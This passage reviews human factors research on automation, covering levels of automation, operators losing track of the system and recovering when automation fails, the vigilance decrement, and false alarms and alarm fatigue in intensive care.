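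The stages overlap in practice. An alert for abnormal blood pressure belongs to information gathering because it directs the nurse's attention, but it also involves analysis, because whoever programmed it had to decide which readings count as abnormal.

### Degree of automation

Researchers who want to compare whole systems need to combine stages and levels. They do this with the degree of automation, which follows three rules. If two systems automate the same stage, the one with the higher level is more automated. If they work at the same level, the one that reaches a later stage is more automated. A system that is both later and higher is also more automated. Four versions of the hospital system show how far these rules go:

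| System | Gathering | Analysis | Choice | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | High | High | None | None |
| Diagnosis and options | High | High | Low | None |
| Full automation | High | High | High | High |
| Two lists | High | Low | Low | None |

The first three are easy to put in order. "Diagnosis and options" adds a list of possible treatments to what "diagnosis only" provides, and "full automation" also chooses one and delivers it. "Two lists" gives the doctor lists of possible causes and treatments. It is clearly less automated than "diagnosis and options", which also lists treatments but gives a single diagnosis.

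The rules cannot rank "two lists" against "diagnosis only". "Two lists" reaches a later stage, since it helps to choose a treatment, but it does less of the analysis. Adding up scores does not solve the problem, because the ranking depends on how the stages are weighted. If none counts as 0, low as 1 and high as 2, both systems score 4. If choosing an action counts double, "two lists" scores higher, by 5 to 4. If analysis counts double, "diagnosis only" scores higher, by 6 to 5. Justifying either set of weights would require a common unit for help with a diagnosis and help with a treatment, and nobody has established one.

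The degree of automation is therefore an ordinal measure. It can rank some systems but does not measure how far apart they are. Researchers have mostly avoided experiments that compare systems it cannot rank, but designers cannot always avoid such comparisons. A hospital with a limited budget, for example, may well have to choose between better diagnosis and some help with treatment.

### Do the scales help designers?

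In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought the levels focused too much on the computer and too little on how the computer and its operator work together. It also pointed out that a system performs many functions at once, so it can be at several levels at the same time.

Some airlines ran into the second problem when they tried to use levels. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted at length in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, found that several airlines had started with a fixed hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. But pilots can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system in different combinations, and it isn't obvious whether an aircraft with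 only the autopilot on is at a higher or lower level than one with only the automatic throttle on. After some experience, these airlines dropped the rigid definitions and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to a 2018 paper by David Kaber, a human factors researcher who had helped develop such scales. By their account, Kaber acknowledged that experiments on levels of automation had produced inconsistent results, and that models based on human information processing might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He still wanted to keep the scales and make them more detailed, because they were useful and researchers had no better alternative to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a model that predicts poorly is of little use in designing a dangerous plant, and that a lack of alternatives is no reason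 to keep it. They also doubted that more detail would help, since a scale with enough categories to cover every system would describe each one separately. De Winter and Dodou had made much the same complaint about the successors to the Fitts list.

Wickens defended the stages and levels in the same exchange. He had also co-written the broadest test of them, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The experiments' results varied, but on average, a higher degree of automation went with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. If that pattern holds in real workplaces, a designer about to automate a later stage knows in advance to look for worse performance after a failure.

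Jamieson and Skraaning question whether it holds there. Only 4 of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of those the participants were military personnel working outside their expertise. The meta-analysis scored the agreement between the degree of automation and performance from −1 to 1. For routine performance, the four experiments scored −0.82, 0, 0 and 1, so they showed no consistent pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning had also tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, where more automation made no difference to performance but improved situation awareness. They accept that the scales may predict what happens in simple tasks that students learn in a few hours.

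Their evidence does more to show how little anyone knows about professionals than to show that the scales fail. The method ranked results by statistical significance, so a small experiment could score 0 even if there was a real difference. Four such scores could not establish a pattern. But anyone who wants designers of safety-critical systems to rely on the scales should have better evidence, which may never arrive. Fitts and colleagues had already asked for research that would let designers compare people and machines on particular tasks. In 1985 Harold Price reviewed methods of allocating tasks and wrote that they depended on large quantities of data about human performance, calibrated to each new design, and that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will".

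Engineers outside aviation have also tried the scales. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, described two of the best-known scales, which a technical group had spent five or six meetings reviewing. He asked whether anyone present found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Kaber, who defends the scales, could point to carmakers and regulators, who use the levels of driving automation published by the standards body SAE International. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that this standard leaves out automatic emergency braking, even though such braking intervenes in the driving. Neither example is strong evidence, because the workshop was a small sample and an industry can adopt a standard that doesn't improve its designs.

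The scales are more useful for describing a design than for choosing one. A hospital buying an "automated" infusion system can use the levels to establish precisely with the engineer whether the pump waits for approval or only allows time for a veto, but not to determine which is safer on a busy ward at night. The scales also leave out questions that arise when several people and machines work together. When Jamieson and his colleagues planned how crews would run highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or a single one that coordinated the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels of automation.

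## Losing track of the system, and recovery when automation fails

A nurse whose infusion pump chooses the dose has one fewer decision to make. If the pump stops, she has to work out what it was doing and why before she can take over. People who have been watching automation instead of doing the task may intervene slowly or poorly, which researchers call *out-of-the-loop performance*. Bainbridge predicted this problem by reasoning, and later researchers measured it. Researchers still disagree about whether it gets worse as the degree of automation rises and how much it affects professionals.

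### What goes wrong

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) divides the problem of recovering when automation fails into noticing that something is wrong, understanding what it is, and having the skill to correct it.

People miss failures partly because they stop looking. In Wickens's model of visual attention, people are more likely to look at a display if it is conspicuous, if they expect something to happen there and if it matters to their task, and less likely if looking takes effort. Reliable automation makes operators expect less to happen, so they may hardly glance at a reading even when they know it is vital. Wickens's example is the Boeing 747SP from the first section, whose crew failed to monitor engine thrust.

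Automation weakens operators' understanding because people remember information better when they produce it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. An air traffic controller who decides to send one aircraft below another has to think about both altitudes. If a computer makes the decision and she only approves it, she may never think about either. Many automated systems also hinder understanding by not showing what they are doing or why.

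Manual skill fades over a longer period, as a later section explains. But even a skilled operator who doesn't know the system's current state can make the wrong correction, as the ship's mate did after only a few minutes on watch.

### From monitoring to levels of control

The first experiments compared manual control with monitoring, as Wickens and Kessel did with tracking tasks and Ephrath and Young did in the cockpit. Manual control had an advantage, plausibly because a person who steers by hand tests the system with every movement and can feel when it responds oddly. But these experiments compared only the two extremes, so they couldn't show whether a small amount of automation does a small amount of harm.

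In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to make or recommend decisions. They varied how much control the participants kept. After the system failed, participants with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness participants lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought intermediate levels of automation might be the best compromise.

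On a scale from −1 to 1, the 2014 meta-analysis from the previous section scored this experiment −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after the failure. Both therefore got worse fairly consistently as automation increased. Workload scored 0. The participants apparently lost track of the task without finding it any easier, so overload is hard to blame. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

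Endsley's next large experiment did not repeat this pattern. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which she wrote with David Kaber, tested more levels of automation in a dynamic control task. In the meta-analysis, awareness in this experiment tended to improve with more automation (+0.60). Workload also rose (+0.80), and performance after a failure barely changed (+0.03). Single experiments in this field are too small and too different to settle the question, so researchers tried to combine them.

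### The lumberjack effect

Wickens and his colleagues call the trade-off between routine performance and recovery the *lumberjack effect*: the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

In one of their own experiments, participants moved a simulated robotic arm, modelled on one NASA uses, with the help of three camera views. They had to reach a target without hitting a table or entering a no-go zone. They did this by hand, with an orange line that showed the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. Several hours of practice and six trials passed without a fault. In the seventh trial, the coordinates were wrong and the path led into the table. The warning that should have sounded near a hazard also failed. People steering by hand received wrong coordinates too, so everyone faced the same error.

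According to Wickens, the autopilot gave the best results when the coordinates were right and the worst when they were wrong. The orange line also improved normal performance, but it did little harm when it was wrong. This fits the idea that people who still have to steer keep watching where they are going.

The meta-analysis tested the same prediction across 18 experiments, including this one. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Wickens and his three co-authors converted the results to ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation, with manual control at the bottom. They then ranked the systems by performance, treating two as tied unless the difference was statistically significant.

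They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau (τ), which counts pairs. If the system with more automation also performs better, the pair agrees, and if it performs worse, the pair disagrees. When no two systems have the same degree of automation, the formula that allows for ties in performance is

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(all pairs × pairs not tied on performance)

Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and the most automated one does significantly better than the other two, which do not differ significantly. The more automated system does better in two of the three pairs, and the third pair is tied, so τ = 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82. If the more automated system had done significantly better in all three pairs, τ would be 1. The meta-analysis then averaged the τ values and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

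| Measure | Experiments | Mean τ | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | 0.291 | 0.042 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

Return-to-manual performance is how well people do a task by hand just after the automation fails. Three experiments also measured performance on a second task at that point, and none found an effect.

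The benefit in routine use is clear, but the costs are less certain, so Wickens and his co-authors went too far in saying that the results "fairly conclusively" confirmed the lumberjack effect. All the tests were one-tailed, meaning they tested for an effect only in the predicted direction. In the more usual two-tailed tests, the p-values for return-to-manual performance and situation awareness would double to about 0.06 and 0.10, and neither would be significant. The evidence on workload is weaker than the table suggests, because the reported test statistic (t = −1.284, from 12 experiments) corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11.

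The measures also overlap somewhat. Where researchers had not tested situation awareness directly, the meta-analysis counted certain errors, such as following wrong advice, as evidence that people had lost it. Following wrong advice is itself a bad response to a failure, so explaining it by the loss of awareness would be circular. Wickens himself later called the effect on awareness weak and pointed out that the correlation does not prove that losing awareness causes poor recovery.

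### Is there a critical boundary?

The meta-analysis also proposed that these problems get sharply worse once automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. In the hospital example, this is the difference between a system that diagnoses an infection and one that also picks the treatment. The generation effect would explain this, since a doctor who still has to pick a treatment has to think about the patient.

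Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on either side of this boundary. For these, the meta-analysis gives a mean τ of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The second figure comes from only two of the six experiments, both carried out by the researchers who ran the spacecraft experiment described earlier. The analysts also chose this boundary after looking at the data. They tried several other explanations for the differences between experiments, including the participants' expertise and the design of the displays, but none accounted for them.

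The boundary is therefore a good hypothesis for new experiments. For design, it implies that people who may have to take over should stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions. This is more specific than the older advice to prefer medium levels of automation, which the meta-analysis did not support. It found no level below which extra automation was free of risk.

### When more automation pays

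Even a large lumberjack effect would not mean that less automation is better. Suppose that, compared with a simpler system, a highly automated one gains *g* in every routine case and loses *c* more in every failure. If the probability of a failure is *p*, more automation pays when

(1 − p) × g > p × c, which means p < g / (g + c)

In an invented example, automation saves 2 minutes when it works (g) and loses 200 minutes when it fails (c). It saves time on average only if it fails in less than 2 / 202, or about 1%, of cases. At a failure rate of 0.5% it saves an average of 0.99 minutes per case, while at 2% it loses an average of 2.04 minutes per case.

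A designer needs a lot of evidence to know which side of the limit a system is on. To be 95% confident that the probability of a failure is below 1%, they must see about 300 consecutive cases without a failure. The loss from a failure may also depend on how rare failures are, because people monitor automation less when it rarely fails. Suppose engineers reduce the probability of a failure from 1% to 0.5%, but operators then become so inattentive that each failure loses 400 minutes. The limit also falls to about 0.5%, so the improvement gains almost nothing.

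The meta-analysis can't supply values for *g* and *c* because Kendall's tau describes how consistently one ranking follows another. A system that reliably saves a second therefore scores as high as one that reliably saves an hour. A hospital or airline would have to measure the gains and losses in its own work, preferably with its own staff.

### Professional crews

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the nuclear simulator experiment mentioned in the previous section, which researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway ran in 2002 for another purpose. Eight crews carried out test procedures on a plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with a computerised procedure system at three higher degrees of automation. In some tests, a valve failed to close.

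More automation improved the crews' situation awareness, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. It did not significantly affect their workload or how they handled the failures.

The statistics are less one-sided. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports an effect on awareness that is right at the edge of significance (F(3, 63) = 2.68). The operators also rated the difficulties that researchers associate with being out of the loop. They reported more difficulty with more automation, a much clearer effect (F(3, 63) = 5.12) in the opposite direction. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered.

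In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, objected to this and to much else. Their most important objection was that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, such as a procedure system that disappears or recommends the wrong step. In the Halden experiment, the procedure system kept working and the valve failed. It would not be surprising if better support helped a crew deal with a broken valve.

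They also doubted that the experiment had measured the right kind of awareness. The experimenters had asked operators how important various readings were in the current situation, but an operator can know that the position of a valve is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had replied to earlier doubts about this measure by pointing out that it responded to changes of scenario and had worked well in another Halden experiment. That makes the measure less likely to be just noise, but it still does not test whether the operators knew the actual readings.

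Wickens and colleagues also questioned whether eight crews were enough to detect a difference in failure performance. The experiment had not measured routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure performance. They are right, and the experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect. Still, it gives designers of nuclear control rooms a reason to be cautious about an effect that researchers found mostly among students. Wickens and colleagues themselves conclude that the question is open for complex workplaces.

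Other nuclear experiments have not settled the question. In a simulator at the French utility EDF, also in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. But most of the participants were engineers, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system. Qing Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and got results closer to the lumberjack effect. With more automation, performance improved, but workload and situation awareness both fell.

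In 2009 researchers at Halden looked directly for out-of-the-loop episodes. Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. An expert observer pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track of the plant, and the researchers combined these records with performance data, videos and interviews. They found 17 probable episodes. After experts examined the episodes, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the decline in performance they had expected was absent. The experiment did not compare different degrees of automation, so it can't show whether the crews would have done better with less of it.

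### What counts as a failure

The dispute about the valve led to a wider argument. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have never properly defined the failures their theories are about. A definition limited to breakdowns of the support system itself leaves out many of the events that cause accidents, but one that includes any misunderstanding between a person and a machine is too broad to explain much.

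The Boeing 737 MAX shows how hard it can be to recover when automation fails. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. In two fatal accidents, the sensor reading was wrong. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that someone watching that reading while the aircraft climbed normally would have concluded that the sensor was broken. The software had no way to detect the fault and acted as programmed. The designers had expected pilots to recognise the problem and use a standard procedure, but the faulty sensor also set off many other alarms, which the pilots had to make sense of first.

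Skraaning and Jamieson call this a *systemic* automation failure because it arises from how the parts of a system work together. They distinguish it from an *elementary* failure, in which a single automatic component breaks, and from a breakdown in the interaction between people and automation, such as a hidden change of operating mode. They put human and organisational slips in a separate category.

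In his 2021 talk, Wickens had defined failure more broadly than he and his colleagues did when discussing the nuclear experiment. He included cases where automation acts in a way the human does not expect, and gave the 737 MAX accidents as an example. A theory that covers such cases predicts far more than one limited to support systems that break, and the experiments in the meta-analysis mostly tested the narrower theory.

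Several commentators wanted to change the categories or drop them. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, warns that labels influence whom people blame after an accident. "Automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance" to the operator, so an organisation that knew about the problem may escape notice. She would allow several labels for one event. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argues that human factors specialists should focus on whether the interface shows the crew what the automation is doing, both when it has broken and when it is working as designed.

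Operators in an emergency have little use for these categories, because they have to keep the system under control before they can find out which part is at fault. But researchers need to say what they made fail, because people respond differently to different failures. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes a 2021 experiment in which two participants operated a simulated drone with a third team member who was pretending to be an intelligent machine. When a display lost information about the drone's location, the participants worked around the fault by telling each other what they knew. When the supposed machine misunderstood them, they could only keep repeating the request, and many teams moved on without the photograph they needed. Some participants assumed that the mistake was their own, because they expected the machine to know the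 task better than they did.

The nuclear experiments have not yet tested this argument. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) sets out plans to test individual operators on systemic failures, including automatic systems that work against each other.

### Failures at two degrees of automation

An air traffic control experiment published in 2025 complicates the idea that automation is safer when it only supplies information. Its 192 participants supervised simulated traffic with a lower degree of automation, a higher degree, or both. The lower degree highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would narrowly miss each other, and left participants to resolve the conflicts. The higher degree resolved the conflicts for them. The automation failed once for each participant.

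People who had only the highlighting missed the failure more often than people who had only the higher degree of automation, by 42 percentage points. If the lumberjack effect were the only cause, the group with the higher degree should have had the most trouble. The people with highlighting seem to have relied on it to tell them where to look, so they did not look at conflicts that were not highlighted. This does not contradict the meta-analysis on return-to-manual performance, because that measured how well people took over after the automation had stopped, while these participants first had to notice that they needed to take over.

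Combining highlighting with automatic resolution helped if the highlighting kept working. When only the automatic resolution failed, people with both noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people with automatic resolution alone, and their miss rate was 8 points lower. When both failed, their miss rate was 15 points higher.

Whether to add the highlighting therefore depends on how often the two fail together. If *q* is the share of failures that affect both, the highlighting reduces missed failures on average when

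0.15 × q < 0.08 × (1 − q), which means q < 0.08 / 0.23, or about 35%

This leaves out the time saved. It also leaves out cases in which the highlighting fails but the automatic resolution still works, which the experiment did not test. The figures also come from one simulated task. But a designer can often tell in advance whether two functions are likely to fail together by checking whether they depend on the same data. In the robotic arm experiment, the orange line and the autopilot used the same coordinates, so the line could not have shown that the autopilot was heading for the table.

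## Sustained monitoring and alarms

Operators have to notice a failure before they can recover from it, and a plant may run for months without one. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on close watching came from experiments that the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began during the Second World War. Many researchers have since repeated his main result, but they still disagree about its cause. The usual remedy is an automatic alarm, which creates a new problem if most of the alarms are false.

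### Mackworth's clock

Radar operators on British patrol aircraft spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay watching for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to find out why.

He built a simple imitation of the task. A hand moved around a plain white face in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The participant had to press a button after each double jump. According to io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, the hand normally moved once a second and made about 12 double jumps in half an hour, so about one movement in 150 was a signal. A session usually lasted two hours.

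*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Researchers call this the *vigilance decrement*. In later experiments with other tasks, the decrement was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15. This pattern describes groups, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that individuals rarely follow it closely.

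Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Noyes adds in a short history that amphetamines helped for a while.

Later experiments showed that people miss more signals when ordinary events arrive 30 times a minute instead of 5, even if the number of signals stays the same. Their performance also tends to fall further over time. People generally do better when they listen for signals than when they watch for them, partly because they can look away from a screen. Results for more complex displays conflict. In one experiment, people who watched three displays at once began to miss more signals almost immediately. In others, people watched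 between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and their performance declined little or not at all, although they missed many signals throughout.

### Why people detect less

In 2008 Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching for rare signals is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of processing capacity faster than people can replenish it. Grier and colleagues had defended the same position with the workload and stress questionnaires described earlier. People do find these tasks effortful, tiring and stressful, and *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* cites this as evidence against older theories that blamed low arousal. In some experiments, harder tasks also produced a larger decrement. But it is hard to see how a telephone call could restore an exhausted supply.

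According to underload theories, the task gives people too little to think about, so they get bored and begin to respond mindlessly or think about something else. People report more unrelated thoughts as a session goes on, and sometimes perform better when the task is more varied or they have a second one to do. Researchers can't easily use workload ratings to distinguish underload from resource depletion, because keeping your mind on something boring can also take effort. In one experiment, performance declined over time under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, which would fit both theories. Hemmerich and colleagues note that this result does not always replicate.

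People might also become less willing to report signals, even though they still see them as well as before. In signal detection theory, this means their sensitivity stays the same while their response criterion becomes more cautious. Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, suggested this at a symposium in 1961. Participants may begin by expecting more signals than there are, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published experiments that strongly supported this idea. This adjustment is reasonable for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but it can be dangerous in a plant, where a missed fault may do far more harm than a false alarm.

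### The dispute about sensitivity

In 1963, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that only the criterion changed during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. In the late 1970s, Parasuraman proposed that both findings could be right. He concluded that sensitivity falls only if events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard, for example to judge whether a tone is slightly louder than usual. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found that sensitivity also fell in many other kinds of task.

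Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged those findings in 2016, because participants in most vigilance experiments hardly ever raise a false alarm. When people become more cautious, both their hits and their false alarms should fall. If there are already almost no false alarms, only the drop in hits is visible, and it looks like a loss of sensitivity.

Suppose a participant's true *d'* is 4 throughout, but she becomes more cautious and her hit rate drops from 95% to 80%. Her false-alarm rate should then fall from about 0.9% to 0.08%. If each block contains 100 non-signals, the researcher will probably count one false alarm in the first block and none in the last. A rate of zero has no usable z-score, so researchers often count it as half a false alarm. The measured values are then

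First block: *d'* = z(0.95) − z(0.01) = 1.64 + 2.33 = 3.97

Last block: *d'* = z(0.80) − z(0.005) = 0.84 + 2.58 = 3.42

Her sensitivity appears to have fallen although it has not changed at all.

To test this explanation, Thomson and his colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. Some participants also saw words for other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets than the rest of the list, such as household objects. When the analysis included only the animal words, people became more cautious over time but their sensitivity did not fall. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, disputed the argument on theoretical and methodological grounds. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that the argument overlooked much of the earlier research, and think that rejecting losses of sensitivity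 in every kind of task goes too far.

Newer experiments avoid the problem by varying the strength of the signal. Researchers plot how often people report a signal at each strength, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. If people become more cautious, the whole curve moves sideways, because they need a stronger signal before they respond. If they get worse at telling signals from non-signals, the curve becomes less steep. If their attention sometimes lapses completely, they miss even obvious signals, and the top of the curve drops.

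McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found all three changes in 99 young adults. But *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a commentary on their paper, reanalysed data from 553 people who had done a different task and argued that caution and lapses were the general causes. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a more demanding test, in which 356 people judged the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute against a noisy background. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence that sensitivity had not declined. Caution and lapses did increase. In a preregistered replication, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decrement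 to caution and lapses.

This work is evidence against resource depletion, at least as a general explanation, because a person with less capacity to process the signal should become worse at distinguishing it. It fits a combination of mind-wandering and caution much better. The difference affects design, because a brighter signal or clearer display would help people who can't tell a fault from normal operation, but someone whose attention has lapsed needs an interruption or a break.

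Feedback can also help. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task in which measured sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Real operators seldom get such feedback, because it requires someone to know which faults they missed, and an employer with that information would not need them to watch. An employer could plant artificial faults and tell operators how they did, but Bainbridge's objection to staged failures would then apply.

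### Monitoring outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments use faint lights, small shapes or tones, but many operators read numbers. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, therefore tested people on sets of three-digit readings, asking them to judge whether the average was high enough to indicate a signal. Lapses were more common in the last four minutes than in the first four, but people also got better at estimating the average. These changes partly cancelled out, so performance changed little. One set of readings in five contained a signal, whereas signals are rarer in most control rooms.

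The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that experimenters create the decrement by forcing people to do a task they would never choose. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring have also found that people detect less over time. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* adds air traffic control, nuclear plants and airport baggage screening to the list of affected work. People checking mammograms for signs of cancer, however, did not become less sensitive over time. Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that the stakes may explain this, since a participant who misses a double jump faces no consequences. But the stakes were also high for the wartime radar operators who prompted the research.

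The evidence supports expecting monitoring performance to decline over time in some jobs, but not predicting the size of the decline from laboratory results. An operator who moves around, talks to colleagues and adjusts the process gets interruptions that most experiments exclude. People can also miss rare events without any decline over time, so shorter shifts would not necessarily prevent those misses. In an experiment similar to an X-ray baggage search, the error rate was 7% when half of the images contained a target and 30% when fewer than 1% did.

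### Why a good alarm can be wrong most of the time

An alarm does not get bored, but it also has to deal with rare events. Suppose a monitor checks a process repeatedly, and let *p* be the probability that a dangerous event is under way at any one check. The alarm's hit rate is *h* and its false-alarm rate is *f*. It correctly sounds in a share *ph* of all checks, and falsely in a share (1 − *p*)*f*. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

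P(event | alarm) = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If an event is under way at one check in 1,000, and the alarm catches 99% of events and sounds falsely in only 1% of normal checks, 100,000 checks would give these results on average:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Silence | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real. The alarm is right 99% of the time in both columns, but there are 999 times as many normal checks as events. A prompt that asks someone to approve an AI agent's action has the same problem if almost every action is harmless.

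Catching the one remaining event would barely increase the share of alarms that are real, since it would then be 100 of 1,099. Reducing the false-alarm rate makes far more difference. Raising the alarm's threshold can cut that rate from 1% to 0.1%, but with the same sensor the hit rate also falls, to about 94% under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory. In 100,000 checks there would be 94 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so nearly half of the alarms would be real, but five more events would be missed. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how serious a missed event is and on how people respond to an alarm that is usually wrong.

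### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Researchers distinguish between *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance*, which is carrying on with other work when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. A nurse who found nothing wrong after the last nine alarms may finish what she is doing before she checks the tenth. Missed events mainly reduce reliance, because people who know the alarm can stay silent during an emergency have to keep checking the readings themselves. Checking may catch more failures, but it takes up attention that the alarm was installed partly to free for other tasks.

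In the example, silence is wrong about once in 99,000 checks, so an operator has good reason to rely on silence and little reason to hurry when the alarm sounds. Designers often set thresholds this way because missing an event seems worse than raising a false alarm. But if people stop responding, the operator may still miss an event that the alarm detected.

An aid can also be so inaccurate that people would do better without it. In 2007 Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined earlier experiments to estimate the threshold below which this happens. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, citing them among others, puts it at a reliability of around 75%, or a *d'* of 1.35. People depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, but they may keep using it below the threshold.

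The estimate is a useful warning, but it is unsafe as a target when events are rare. With a neutral criterion, a *d'* of 1.35 corresponds to a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. If one check in 1,000 contains an event, only 0.3% of such an aid's alarms will be real. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because an alarm that never sounded would be 99.9% accurate. The FAA had a related problem when it sought an acceptable standard for software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. The software could appear very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on how analysts counted its results.

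### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

Intensive care staff deal with more false alarms than workers almost anywhere else. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and that 86% to 99.5% of patient monitor alarms were false across various studies. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, gives the same range per patient but applies it to the time a nurse is on duty, so the figure is only a rough guide. The review also reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms.

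Alarm counts also depend on the unit and the equipment. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* (Bridi, Louro and da Silva, 2014) reports 426 alarms during 40 hours in a coronary care unit, or nearly 11 an hour. Patient monitors produced 227 of them, and the rest came from infusion pumps, ventilators and other machines. Improving only the monitors would therefore have left almost half of the alarms unchanged.

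To find out whether an alarm was false, someone has to compare it with what was happening to the patient. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored all the monitor data from 461 adults in intensive care, including the heart tracings and alarm settings. Nurse scientists classified 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms as true or false, and agreed 95% of the time.

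Many published figures combine false alarms with *clinically insignificant* ones, which need a different remedy. If an alarm sounds because a patient has moved and disturbed a sensor, it is false, and a better sensor might prevent it. If a patient's oxygen dips below the limit for a few seconds and then recovers, the alarm is accurate but the nurse has nothing to do. A more accurate sensor would not prevent that alarm, but a lower limit or a short delay would. A delay would also postpone the warning when a dip is serious.

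*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond slowly or not at all after too many alarms. Nurses sometimes ignore alarms or turn them off inappropriately. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the US Food and Drug Administration have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue, and the Joint Commission made safer alarm systems a national goal for 2014. These cases establish that alarm fatigue can contribute to a death, but not how often it does. They also don't separate its effect from that of understaffing, since a nurse with too many patients may respond late even to an alarm that is always right.

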